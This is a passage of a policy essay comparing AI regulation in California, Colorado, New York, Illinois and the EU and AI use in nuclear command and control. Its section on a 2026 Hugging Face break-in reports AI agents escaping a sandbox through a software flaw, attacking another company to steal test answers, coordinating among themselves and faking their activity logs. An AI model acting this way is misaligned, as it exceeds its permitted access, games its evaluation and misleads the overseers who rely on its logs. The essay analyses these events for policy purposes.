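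To get the law passed, legislators narrowed its scope. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* notes that the vetoed bill also covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors. The new law leaves these out, and it does not define "primarily". The penalty is $500 per violation. If the authorities punished one violation in 20, skipping the human check would cost an employer an average of $25 in penalties each time, less than many managers earn in an hour. Punitive damages and legal fees could raise the cost for serious offenders. Nobody has enforced the law yet, because it does not take effect until 1 July 2027.

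### The EU's high-risk tier

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in June 2024, is the broadest attempt to prevent recurring errors before they happen. Its high-risk tier covers two groups of systems. One consists of AI that serves as a safety component in products, such as medical devices, which already need an outside safety assessment, or AI that is itself such a product. The other consists of stand-alone systems in eight areas:

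- biometrics, such as identifying people by their faces
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services, including public benefits, credit and health insurance
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- courts and elections

A company that sells a program for ranking job applicants, for example, would have to look for risks throughout the program's life and check the training data for bias. It would also have to write technical documentation, build in automatic logs and tell employers what the program cannot do reliably. A person must be able to understand and override the output, and the program must be accurate and secure enough for its purpose. Before selling the program, the company would assess whether it meets these requirements and register it in an EU database. Afterwards, the company would monitor the program and report serious incidents. Employers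 who use it would also have duties, such as assigning trained staff to oversee it. A provider can avoid most of these duties by documenting that its system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task.

The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It therefore requires a program that ranks applicants for a warehouse job to keep logs, but places no requirements on one that ranks targets for an air strike. The official reason is that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so the exclusion does not show that legislators thought military AI less dangerous. But the EU's main law on AI, though its stated approach is risk-based, still leaves out some of the uses with the worst possible outcomes. California's SB 947 has a similar exemption for some work under federal military and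 national security contracts.

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, moved the date for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and gave systems in regulated products until 2 August 2028. The reasons given in its preamble are that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and that keeping the old date could have raised costs significantly. The delay will also have effects after 2027, because a system on the market before the new date can stay there without meeting the requirements as long as its design does not change significantly. Companies therefore have 16 more months to sell exempt versions.

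The same regulation also banned AI that makes realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and AI that makes child sexual abuse material. A general-purpose image generator falls under the bans if people can foreseeably and repeatedly use it to make such material and its provider has not taken reasonable precautions. The bans apply from 2 December 2026, a year before the postponed duties, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* attributes the bans to a scandal, angry regulators and a coalition of 57 members of the European Parliament.

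The same legislators postponed one set of rules and hurried another in a single vote, so their general attitude to AI cannot explain the difference. The victims of intimate images are easy to identify, and the preamble calls the images a form of sexual violence with potentially lasting harm. But a ban on one practice is also easier to apply than a system of logs, audits and technical standards, which could account for much of the difference in timing.

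### Colorado

Colorado passed a law in May 2024 against discrimination by AI in decisions about jobs, housing, credit and similar matters. It would have required companies to assess the impact of high-risk systems and run programmes to manage the risks. The law was due to take effect in February 2026, but legislators delayed it until June, according to Mondaq's *What To Know About Colorado’s Repeal And Replacement Of Its Landmark AI*. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, before the original had taken effect. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, said he may have been "a little bit ahead of" his time with the first (CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026)).

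The replacement drops the impact assessments and risk programmes. Companies must instead tell people that an automated system is involved in a decision about them. If the decision goes against a person, the company must explain the system's role within 30 days, and the person can correct wrong data and ask for a human review. The maximum fine is $20,000 per violation, and only the attorney general can pursue it (National Law Review, *Colorado's SB 26-189*, 2026). The new law is stricter in some respects, as it has no exemption for small businesses and does not let developers and users of a system shift responsibility for discrimination to each other by contract.

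Mondaq's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing And Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* attributes the change to fears of overregulation, pressure from the Trump administration, and the EU's agreement in May 2026 to postpone its own duties. The EU's delay therefore made Colorado's easier to defend. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the attorney general scheduled a hearing on the detailed rules for 26 October 2026. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that enforcement is suspended because of a lawsuit that Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, brought against the earlier law in April, though it is unclear how far this affects the replacement. Either way, two and a half years after Colorado's first law passed, no company has had to comply with either version.

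### A death or a count?

The table compares how long after adoption each rule starts to bind.

| Rule | Adopted | Starts | Months between | Highest fixed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's second chatbot law | October 2026 | January 2027 | 2 | $25,000 per violation |
| EU ban on intimate images | July 2026 | December 2026 | 5 | €35 million or 7 percent of turnover |
| California's law on firing (SB 947) | September 2026 | July 2027 | 9 | $500 per violation |
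| Adam's Law, main duties | September 2026 | July 2027 | 10 | $15,000 per child |
| Colorado, from its first law | May 2024 | January 2027 | 31 | $20,000 per violation |
| EU duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | June 2024 | December 2027 | 42 | €15 million or 3 percent of turnover |

The two broad laws on automated decisions are the slowest. They cover many industries, so they have many opponents, and most of the people they would protect will never know that a program treated them unfairly. The rules on chatbots and intimate images concern harms that a family or a victim can describe in a sentence. SB 947 had no famous victim but started almost as quickly as those rules. It did so only after a veto and the loss of half its scope. Counted from McNerney's first bill, it will have taken 31 months, as long as Colorado's law.

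A few deaths seem to have done more to prompt regulation than a large number of errors. Kentucky's complaint connected Character.AI to at least two suicides, on a service with more than 20 million users a month, according to LEX 18's *Kentucky becomes first state to sue AI chatbot company*. Two cases were too few to show how dangerous the service was on average. Yet legislators acted within two years of the first, while Robodebt continued for about four years and affected 433,000 people. The families also had a written record of what the chatbot had told their children, whereas rejected job applicants usually have no comparable record.

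Adam Raine's death cannot be the whole explanation. Before his parents sued, Garcia was already campaigning in California and New York was already preparing its first law. Politicians also find it easier to protect children than adults, and OpenAI's support removed an opponent. Hochul signed New York's second law during an election campaign, as public warnings about existential risks from AI grew, so fear of catastrophe may have helped pass a rule on a much smaller harm.

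The deaths also give some support to the argument from severity. A refused loan is a small harm that a bank can reverse, while a suicide is irreversible, so legislators who dealt with chatbots first were addressing the harm that is more severe for each victim. They did not respond to the number of people harmed. We would need a case of irreversible harm to anonymous victims to tell whether legislators were moved by irreversibility or by seeing a victim's name and photograph. The health system's algorithm that gave Black patients too little care may be such a case, because some of those patients may have died for lack of treatment, but no family can prove that a relative was among them.

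## How feared catastrophes and near misses lead to rules

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have also each adopted a law meant to stop the most powerful AI models from causing a catastrophe, and all four did so before any model had caused one. This supports the argument that severity makes governments willing to regulate, though how strongly depends on what the laws require companies to do. A near miss in July 2026 tested California's law.

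### How many deaths make a catastrophe

The first American attempt was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which Governor Newsom vetoed that September. It aimed to prevent "critical harm", which covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The term also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a barely supervised model doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill gave no number for "mass casualties". It applied to models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed the ability to shut it down completely. The developer could not have released the model if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have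 had to hire an outside auditor every year.

A year later Newsom signed a lighter bill, SB 53, by the same senator, Scott Wiener. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Developers with revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a plan for managing these risks, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Brookings estimates that about five to eight companies are large enough to qualify. The law does not ban dangerous releases or require audits, and the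 maximum fine is $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O’Melveny.

New York's legislature passed the *Responsible AI safety and education act*, or RAISE Act, in June 2025 (New York State Senate, 2025). That version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries and banned any release that posed an unreasonable risk of reaching it. The amended version (New York State Senate, 2026) copies California's definition and drops the ban. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, uses the same definition but also requires a yearly independent audit from 2028.

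The EU's AI Act regulates "systemic risk" and sets no threshold for deaths. Systemic risk means large-scale harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society that can spread through the many products built on one model. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Developers must test for the risks and reduce them, secure the model and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to make a company withdraw a model from the market.

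| Law | Harm it aims to prevent | Can it keep a model off the market? | Compulsory outside audit | Deadline for incident reports | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Mass casualties or $500 million | Yes | Yearly | 72 hours | 10 percent of the cost of training, then 30 percent |
| RAISE Act, 2025 version | 100 dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion | Yes | No | 72 hours | $10 million, then $30 million |
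| SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion | No | No | 15 days | $1 million |
| RAISE Act, amended | Same as SB 53 | No | No | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| SB 315 | Same as SB 53 | No | Yearly from 2028 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU systemic-risk duties | No figure | Yes | No | Without undue delay | €15 million or 3 percent of turnover |

There is no consistent relationship between the size of the harms a law targets and the strength of its duties. New York and California seem to link larger harms with stronger duties. New York lowered its threshold from 100 people to 50 in the same rewrite that removed the ban. An earlier draft of California's SB 53, which a California Assembly committee analysed, had a threshold of 100 people and required audits from 2030, and the final law has neither. But Illinois kept the threshold of 50 and brought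 the audits back. SB 1047 combined the lowest dollar figure with some of the heaviest duties, and the EU's power to withdraw a model doesn't depend on a number of deaths.

The stage a bill had reached is a better predictor of how strict it was. Both chambers in California and both in New York voted to ban the release of AI models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Newsom vetoed the California bill, and New York's ban was removed when the bill was rewritten after the legislature's vote. So the legislators were willing to accept a strong duty, but only the version a governor would accept became law.

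The thresholds are also low for something called a catastrophe. A train crash that seriously injures 51 people would be large enough, and British regulators used almost the same number, 50 deaths, for a bad accident at a single chemical plant. Courts and insurers keep working after accidents of that size. None of the American laws adds duties for a risk of killing a million people, so they are evidence that governments will legislate against large accidents, but little evidence of whether governments are more willing to prevent a collapse of society.

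### Does it take a disaster?

Political scientists call an event that pushes an issue onto the agenda a focusing event. Thomas Birkland, who studied hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster* (1997), described such events as sudden and fairly rare. In his account, they do harm or reveal that greater harm is possible, mainly affect one place or group, and become known to officials and the public at about the same time.

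Birkland argues that a disaster changes policy mainly by helping people who already want a new one, so much depends on whether they are organised and have a proposal ready. Congress had failed for more than a decade to agree on a law about liability for oil spills when the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in March 1989. By August 1990 it had passed the Oil Pollution Act, because bills already existed and environmental groups pushed for them. After hurricanes, Congress tended to debate relief instead, because few groups were lobbying for ways to reduce future damage.

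California, New York, Illinois and the EU all passed AI laws before a disaster, so the more pessimistic claim that governments regulate only after one is false as a general rule. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, expressed that pessimism about military AI, telling VOA that deadly mistakes would go on "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". A weaker version of the claim, that governments can impose only light duties before a disaster, fits the three American laws fairly well but not the European one.

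Some argue that even the weaker version is too pessimistic, because an AI catastrophe would differ from an oil spill or a plane crash. Politicians could wait for an oil spill before acting because it wouldn't kill them. An AI catastrophe might kill everybody, including the people in charge, and might come without any smaller disaster first. Officials who understood this would treat it like the threat of war, for which governments prepare without waiting for an attack. Governments understood what nuclear weapons could do before anyone had detonated one, and after the Second World War both the United States and the Soviet Union said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament. On this view, people are inattentive to the danger rather than indifferent to it, and a harmless incident or a clear explanation could get their attention.

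The nuclear precedent is weaker than it looks. The governments that understood the bomb before the first detonation responded by building it, and the postwar disarmament plans failed because the two sides could not agree on the details. The argument also holds only if politicians believe they could really die this way. Americans in Coleman and colleagues' survey put the chance of human extinction within a century at only 5 percent, and politicians may be no more worried. Still, the argument yields the testable prediction that an incident with no deaths can be enough to make governments act.

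### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for download, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said its own agents had done it. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, describe how this happened. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, one of them unreleased, could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off the filters that normally block such work and confined the agents to a sandbox, a computing environment with no internet access. The agents found a previously unknown software flaw, used it to get online, and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

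Nobody was hurt in the attack, which KQED reports involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, investigated and reported in late August. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, about 1,200 agents had found a shared message board, 700 had joined the attack, and agents had faked parts of their own activity logs.

In Birkland's terms, this was a good candidate for a focusing event. It was sudden and new, it suggested that worse could follow, and the public learned of it as early as most officials did. Advocates also had a proposal ready in SB 1047, which had been shelved two years earlier.

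California's existing law, SB 53, did not apply to the break-in, however. It requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident", a list that New York and Illinois copied. Three of the four require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the break-in might meet some of these conditions but doubted it met them all. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told legislators that it "did not meet the threshold".

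He spoke before METR published its findings. Arnold and Llerena had doubts partly because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing, and the faked logs suggest that they had. The condition about catastrophic risk is still hard to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena point out that the rule is circular, because an agency needs the details of an incident to judge whether it shows a higher risk, but a company has to supply them only if the incident is already known to qualify. Even then, the company has to give little more than the date, its reason for reporting and a short description.

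In their last amendments to SB 53, California legislators restricted some categories of incident to those that cause harm and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Assembly analysis.

Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. He is probably right about the bill's reporting rule, which applied to any incident in which a model acted on its own or important technical controls failed, if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was deceived or injured. But the bill's ban on dangerous models may not have applied, because it exempted training and reasonable evaluation, and the agents escaped during an evaluation. The bill might have been more useful before July. OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, and Reuters has linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German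 website that month, which the company had not disclosed. If either event met the bill's definition, OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report it to the attorney general.

Compulsory audits might also have examined more than the voluntary investigation did. METR and Redwood Research, which investigated with OpenAI's permission, could look at only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. They agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards or its response had worked. SB 1047 would have given auditors access to whatever they needed to check whether the company was following its own safety plan.

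### What governments did next

Politicians spoke out within days of OpenAI's admission, and the industry also reacted. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had suspended some of its training for two weeks. In September, after another agent got around restrictions on internet use, it paused most work that gave its most capable models access to tools. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development. These steps by companies and employees don't count on the scale of government action from statement to enforcement, but they made it easier for politicians to ask for more.

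| Date in 2026 | Step | Place on the ladder |
|---|---|---|
| July | Representative Greg Casar calls for compulsory safety testing and disclosure of incidents | Statement |
| By September | California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announces an investigation | A first move towards enforcement |
| 3 September | Wiener, the New York assemblyman Alex Bores and other legislators call for slower development | Statement |
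| 29 September | Donald Trump and six technology companies sign an accord at the White House | Voluntary pledge |
| November | Trump speaks against "globalist" regulation in Shenzhen | Statement against limits |
| November | Representative Yassamin Ansari calls for a ban on superintelligence | Statement |

Casar also demanded international cooperation against "absolute disaster", Fortune (2026) reported within days of OpenAI's admission. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July (Dougherty, 2026), ten days before Hugging Face announced the break-in, so the law was not a response to that announcement. In September, Mission Local reported that the United States still had no comprehensive federal law on AI, and in November Ansari urged Congress not to wait until 2027.

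In the White House accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. California had dropped audits from SB 53, and Illinois will not require them until 2028, so on paper the accord goes further than California's law and provides for audits sooner than Illinois does. But it has no legal force, so a company that ignored it would face complaints but no fine.

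At the Shenzhen summit, Trump called AI "almost completely good" and opposed anything that would stifle it, but he also said that it had some bad elements and "we have to be careful", VOA reports. He had signed the accord about seven weeks earlier, so he seems willing to have companies police themselves but not to have anyone else police them.

Of these steps, Bonta's investigation could cost a company the most, though that depends on which law he can use. If SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in, he may have to rely on older laws, as the attorneys general who sued over chatbots did.

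### Why the response took this form

Severity explains only part of the response. The possible harm was just as large in 2024, when eight Californian members of Congress wrote to Governor Newsom about SB 1047 and called the dangers that motivated it "hypothetical". In July 2026, those dangers came to seem more likely.

A simple calculation shows how much one surprise can do. Suppose an official thought there was a 5 percent chance that advanced models are hard to contain, so that a serious escape has an even chance of happening in any year. Otherwise they are easy to contain, and the yearly chance is 1 percent. After one escape, the official should put the chance that models are hard to contain at

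(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 72 percent

This calculation doesn't include severity. A second escape would raise the figure to 99 percent, and a third would add less than one point. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents soon after OpenAI did, so by the autumn another incident may not have surprised officials much. The real change would be more gradual, because the companies run similar tests and their failures aren't independent. But if governments act because they are surprised, a later and more serious incident could get a smaller response than the first.

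Company interests partly explain the form the rules have taken. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the break-in. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had already supported SB 315, according to the Daily Herald. These laws cost them little, since a $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to be covered. A common rule also spares the companies from meeting different ones in each state. The present laws exempt companies with revenue below $500 million from the main duties, so it is hard to argue that large companies support them to keep small competitors out, though that could become true if states lowered the limit. Self-interested companies may also be sincerely worried, since a company that wants to slow down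 has good reason to ask for a law that slows its rivals too.

Fear of China and of foreign models mostly discouraged governments from regulating. Wiener, who has campaigned for AI rules longer than most legislators, stopped short of calling for a complete pause. He said one reason was that anybody can already download powerful models, many of them developed overseas. The break-in gave people who worry about foreign models a new argument. According to the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face*, Hugging Face tried to trace the attack with American models, but their safety restrictions got in the way, so it used a Chinese model instead. This could be a reason for America to want better restrictions or fewer of them. Trump's boast in Shenzhen that the United States leads the world in superintelligence suggests he would prefer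 fewer.

These explanations can all be partly true. Surprise can explain the timing of the reaction, and company interest and rivalry can explain why it stayed mild. The severity of the possible harm is still needed to explain why anyone cared about an attack meant only to cheat on a test. Break-ins at companies are common, and hardly any lead members of Congress to talk of absolute disaster.

### Do high thresholds protect the industry?

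One objection to these laws is that they let companies look regulated without addressing the harm they do. SB 53's threshold is more than 50 victims in a single incident, so Adam Raine's suicide would not count. Sixty suicides over a year, each after conversations with the same chatbot, probably wouldn't count either. Victims also cannot sue under the New York or Illinois laws, which leave fines to the attorney general.

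The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February, illustrates the objection. It would free developers from liability for critical harms unless they caused them intentionally or recklessly. In return, developers would only have to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report. A company could then use its safety protocol as a defence if victims of a catastrophe sued it.

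The laws that New York and Illinois enacted explicitly add to the duties in other laws, so a family can still sue under ordinary product liability law. The remaining objection is that legislators who have passed a law on AI catastrophe may feel they have dealt with AI. California's record counts against this, since Newsom also signed Adam's Law and the law on automated firing within about a year of signing SB 53.

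Supporters of the narrow laws reply that nothing broader could have passed. This is a fair explanation of the laws' limited duties, since Newsom vetoed the bill with audits and a release ban and signed the one without them, and New York dropped its own ban. It also matches what opponents in Congress say now. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the eight members who had opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local after the break-in that they had no regrets, and Khanna said he would rather have a federal regulator.

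The reply works less well as a defence of the high thresholds. SB 1047 was also limited to mass casualties and enormous damage, and Newsom vetoed it anyway. Adam's Law deals with harm that can kill one child at a time, yet it requires audits and OpenAI supported it. The industry and the governor can therefore accept a law without a threshold of 50 victims.

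## Nuclear command and control: the most severe case

A nuclear war would irreversibly harm far more people than the 50-victim threshold in the American AI laws. If severity makes governments accept limits, the effect should be clearest in nuclear command and control. This consists of the sensors, communications, people and procedures a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold nuclear use. Even Richards and colleagues expected critics and supporters of the extinction warnings to agree on a limit here. Several nuclear-armed states have promised that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. But none of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for a 2025 United Nations resolution that demanded human control over the rest of the command and control system as well.

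### Where AI can enter the system

Computers have handled nuclear warnings for decades, and ordinary software and a faulty chip caused the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980. The present dispute is about AI, which an analysis from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, defines as programs that learn from large datasets instead of following fixed rules. Militaries could use such programs at six points between the first sign of an attack and the launch of a missile.

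The earliest point where AI could be used in nuclear command and control is the warning sensors. A program trained on satellite images might distinguish a rocket motor from sunlight on clouds better than the Soviet system did in 1983. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, lists fewer false alarms among the reasons states want AI here. But no country has come under nuclear missile attack, so developers have few real examples to train on. RSIS warns that a system that does well in simulations may struggle in actual operations. An enemy who tampered with the training data could also make the program ignore a particular threat, and the fault might stay hidden until a crisis.

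Even a program that prevents most false alarms could raise the risk that somebody fatally misjudges one. In the earlier example, there were five serious false alarms a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal misjudgment, for a yearly risk of 1 in 2,000. Suppose a new program prevents four of the five. Officers now see one false alarm a year and have learned to trust the program, so their chance of fatally misjudging that alarm rises to 1 in 1,000. This doubles the yearly risk to 1 in 1,000. The program lowers the risk only if officers become less than five times as likely to misjudge the remaining alarm. The numbers are invented, but a military that counted only its false alarms would not detect this effect.

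AI could also merge satellite data, radar tracks and intelligence reports into a single picture. In June 1980 officers recognised the alarm as false partly because different command posts saw different numbers of missiles. A program that reconciled the conflicting figures before anyone saw them would have removed that clue. Such a program could also make one bad source look like two, for instance by classifying a doubtful radar track as hostile because intelligence reports already pointed to an attack.

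A program could reroute messages around damaged communication links. If it failed or someone hacked it, it could delay a warning or reject a genuine stand-down order as a forgery.

Planning gets less attention because it happens long before a crisis. In a comparison reproduced by the Observer Research Foundation, Alice Saltini of the European Leadership Network found that Russian sources describe using AI to plan retaliation, and that sources in the United States, China and Russia all discuss using it for targeting. Daryl Kimball, who directs a Washington group that promotes arms control, warned in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) that the speed of AI could weaken human oversight of plans as well as decisions. If a program had underestimated how many people a strike would kill, a president who approved the strike would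 be relying on that wrong estimate.

In a crisis, an AI program could rank a leader's options within seconds. RSIS notes that such a recommendation can seem more objective than a colleague's opinion, so people under pressure may rely on it too heavily. Karim (2026), in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*, reports a warning that AI in defence systems could leave leaders less time to defuse a crisis.

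AI could also give officers more time. If it saved them a minute in the model by Barrett and colleagues, the share of false alarms still unresolved at the three-minute deadline would fall from about 40 percent to about 30 percent. The benefit would disappear if commanders used the minute to act sooner.

If a program could fire nuclear missiles by itself, a false alarm or an intruder could start a war, and nobody could refuse the launch order. A government might still be tempted to build such a program if it feared that an enemy would kill its leaders before they could retaliate. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for that situation in the 1980s. It could pass on launch orders automatically, although by most accounts officers in a bunker still had to consent.

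At the other five points, a mistake has to get past at least one person before it causes a war. That safeguard depends on what the person can see. A president might learn from a merged display that missiles are coming, then read a ranked list of possible responses. If nobody can check the display in time, the president makes the decision only in a formal sense.

Militaries already use AI for some of this work. In March 2026, the commander of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, said that AI was "now integral" to its mission because it helps interpret large streams of data, according to Kimball. The commander did not say that AI judges whether an attack is under way. Still, limiting AI in data analysis would deprive the command of something it values, but it has not said it wants the automatic launch that a ban would prevent.

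### What governments promised before 2025

Britain and France have gone furthest in their wording. The preamble of UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), notes their long-standing policy of keeping people in control of, and involved in, every action "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". The United States used very similar words in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a public statement of nuclear policy, when it promised to keep a human in the loop, which means a person must approve an action before a system carries it out.

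The word "informing" extends these promises beyond the launch order to the warning and advice that precede it, but still allows AI to be used in both. A government could let a program judge whether missiles were coming, have an officer press a button to confirm, and truthfully claim that a person had been involved. The wording also lets each government decide which actions are "critical".

On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that the United States and China would "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The agreement is more impressive than a promise between allies because the two countries are rivals. It is narrower than the British and French policy, since it covers only the final decision.

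### The vote on resolution 80/23

In the autumn of 2025, Mexico proposed the General Assembly's first resolution on AI in nuclear command and control. The Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. In it, the Assembly demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained over command, control and communications systems" for nuclear weapons, whether or not those systems use AI, until states have eliminated all nuclear weapons. It also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that such systems would not start decisions about using nuclear weapons by themselves, and to explain voluntarily how they carry out those policies.

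These requests are mild. The resolution is not legally binding, does not ban AI from any part of the system, and lets states withhold information for national security reasons. Even so, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

Few of the recorded objections concerned human control of the launch decision. According to RSIS, France, the United Kingdom and the United States complained that the text left out the possible benefits of AI for nuclear command, and China's reasoning was similar. Russia thought the nuclear-weapon states should discuss the matter among themselves before the General Assembly did. Pakistan argued that the text covered too few of the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons and overlooked differences in how states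 manage their systems and what they disclose.

India explained its abstention in a debate transcribed in the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Its delegate said that people would decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but argued that AI might improve nuclear command and control and that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology. Japan, which has no nuclear weapons but relies on American protection, also abstained and asked for a better balance between risks and opportunities.

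Some supporters had doubts too. Switzerland voted in favour but said the text did not address what human control would require for nuclear weapons. It also thought one paragraph might overstate the danger by implying that AI errors could directly cause a nuclear incident. Egypt regretted that the sponsors had given up much of their original ambition to seek agreement, and that the nuclear-armed states still did not support the text. If Egypt is right, weakening the demands did not make those states more willing to accept them.

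On the same day, the Assembly voted on two other resolutions about military AI and on one supporting the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans them for states that join it. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) gives the results.

| Subject of the resolution | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
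| Military AI in general | 167 | 5 | 5 |
| Autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| AI in nuclear command and control | 118 | 9 | 44 |
| The nuclear ban treaty | 119 | 45 | 12 |

Mexico's resolution on nuclear command dealt with the most severe harm of the three AI resolutions but had the least support, which suggests that severity alone does not win votes. The comparison is a little unfair, because the resolution on military AI called for little more than informal talks in Geneva, while Mexico's contained a demand. Many states also probably voted according to their general position on nuclear weapons, since almost the same number supported the resolution on the nuclear ban treaty. Still, adding AI seems to have softened the opposition. Mexico's resolution had 36 fewer votes against it than the treaty resolution. Japan opposed the treaty resolution but abstained on Mexico's, and Switzerland abstained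 on the treaty resolution but supported Mexico's.

The change of president partly explains the American vote. The United States supported a resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed a similar one in 2025, when its delegation said the text risked leading to a "global governance regime" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). But Donald Trump's dislike of international regulation cannot explain why Britain and France, which did not oppose the general resolution, voted against the one on nuclear command.

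### Talks and statements in 2026

Resolution 80/23 had asked states to work out common understandings at meetings of the relevant treaties. The most important of these is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in which five recognised nuclear powers accept a duty to negotiate on disarmament and the other members agree not to acquire nuclear weapons. Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) reports that the treaty's review conference ended in May 2026 without consensus. Members of the largest nuclear treaty therefore agreed no text on AI or any other subject. This does not show that they rejected limits on AI, because the conference also had to reach agreement on many other subjects.

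The United States and China made more progress with each other. After a summit in September, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. The channel could still be useful in a crisis, as the Cold War hotline was meant to be. But it would help the two governments talk about a failure only after it had begun, and it would not limit what either may automate.

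India returned to the subject at the General Assembly's disarmament committee on 19 October 2026. Manish Tewari, a member of parliament speaking for India, acknowledged that AI in nuclear command and control "raises real questions" and repeated that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times (2026). He also said India was ready to turn its policy of never using nuclear weapons first into a multilateral legal agreement. He made no comparable offer on AI in the reported speech, though a rule on first use is much easier to write than one on software.

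After Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Scott Bessent described an understanding on military AI. The public knows it only from the American side's spoken account, since VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks contains it. In a sentence quoted by AsiaOne, Bessent said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". These are different rules. The first would extend to targeting and perhaps to the assessment of warnings, while the second might apply only to the order to attack. The understanding therefore covers more than nuclear weapons, unlike the one of 2024.

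Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council welcomed the idea but told VOA that governments had to define which decisions must stay in human hands. Otherwise, he thought, commanders could start relying on machine recommendations under the pressure of war. He also said there were still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start or escalate a war. Without them, officials cannot easily say which decisions a rule should cover.

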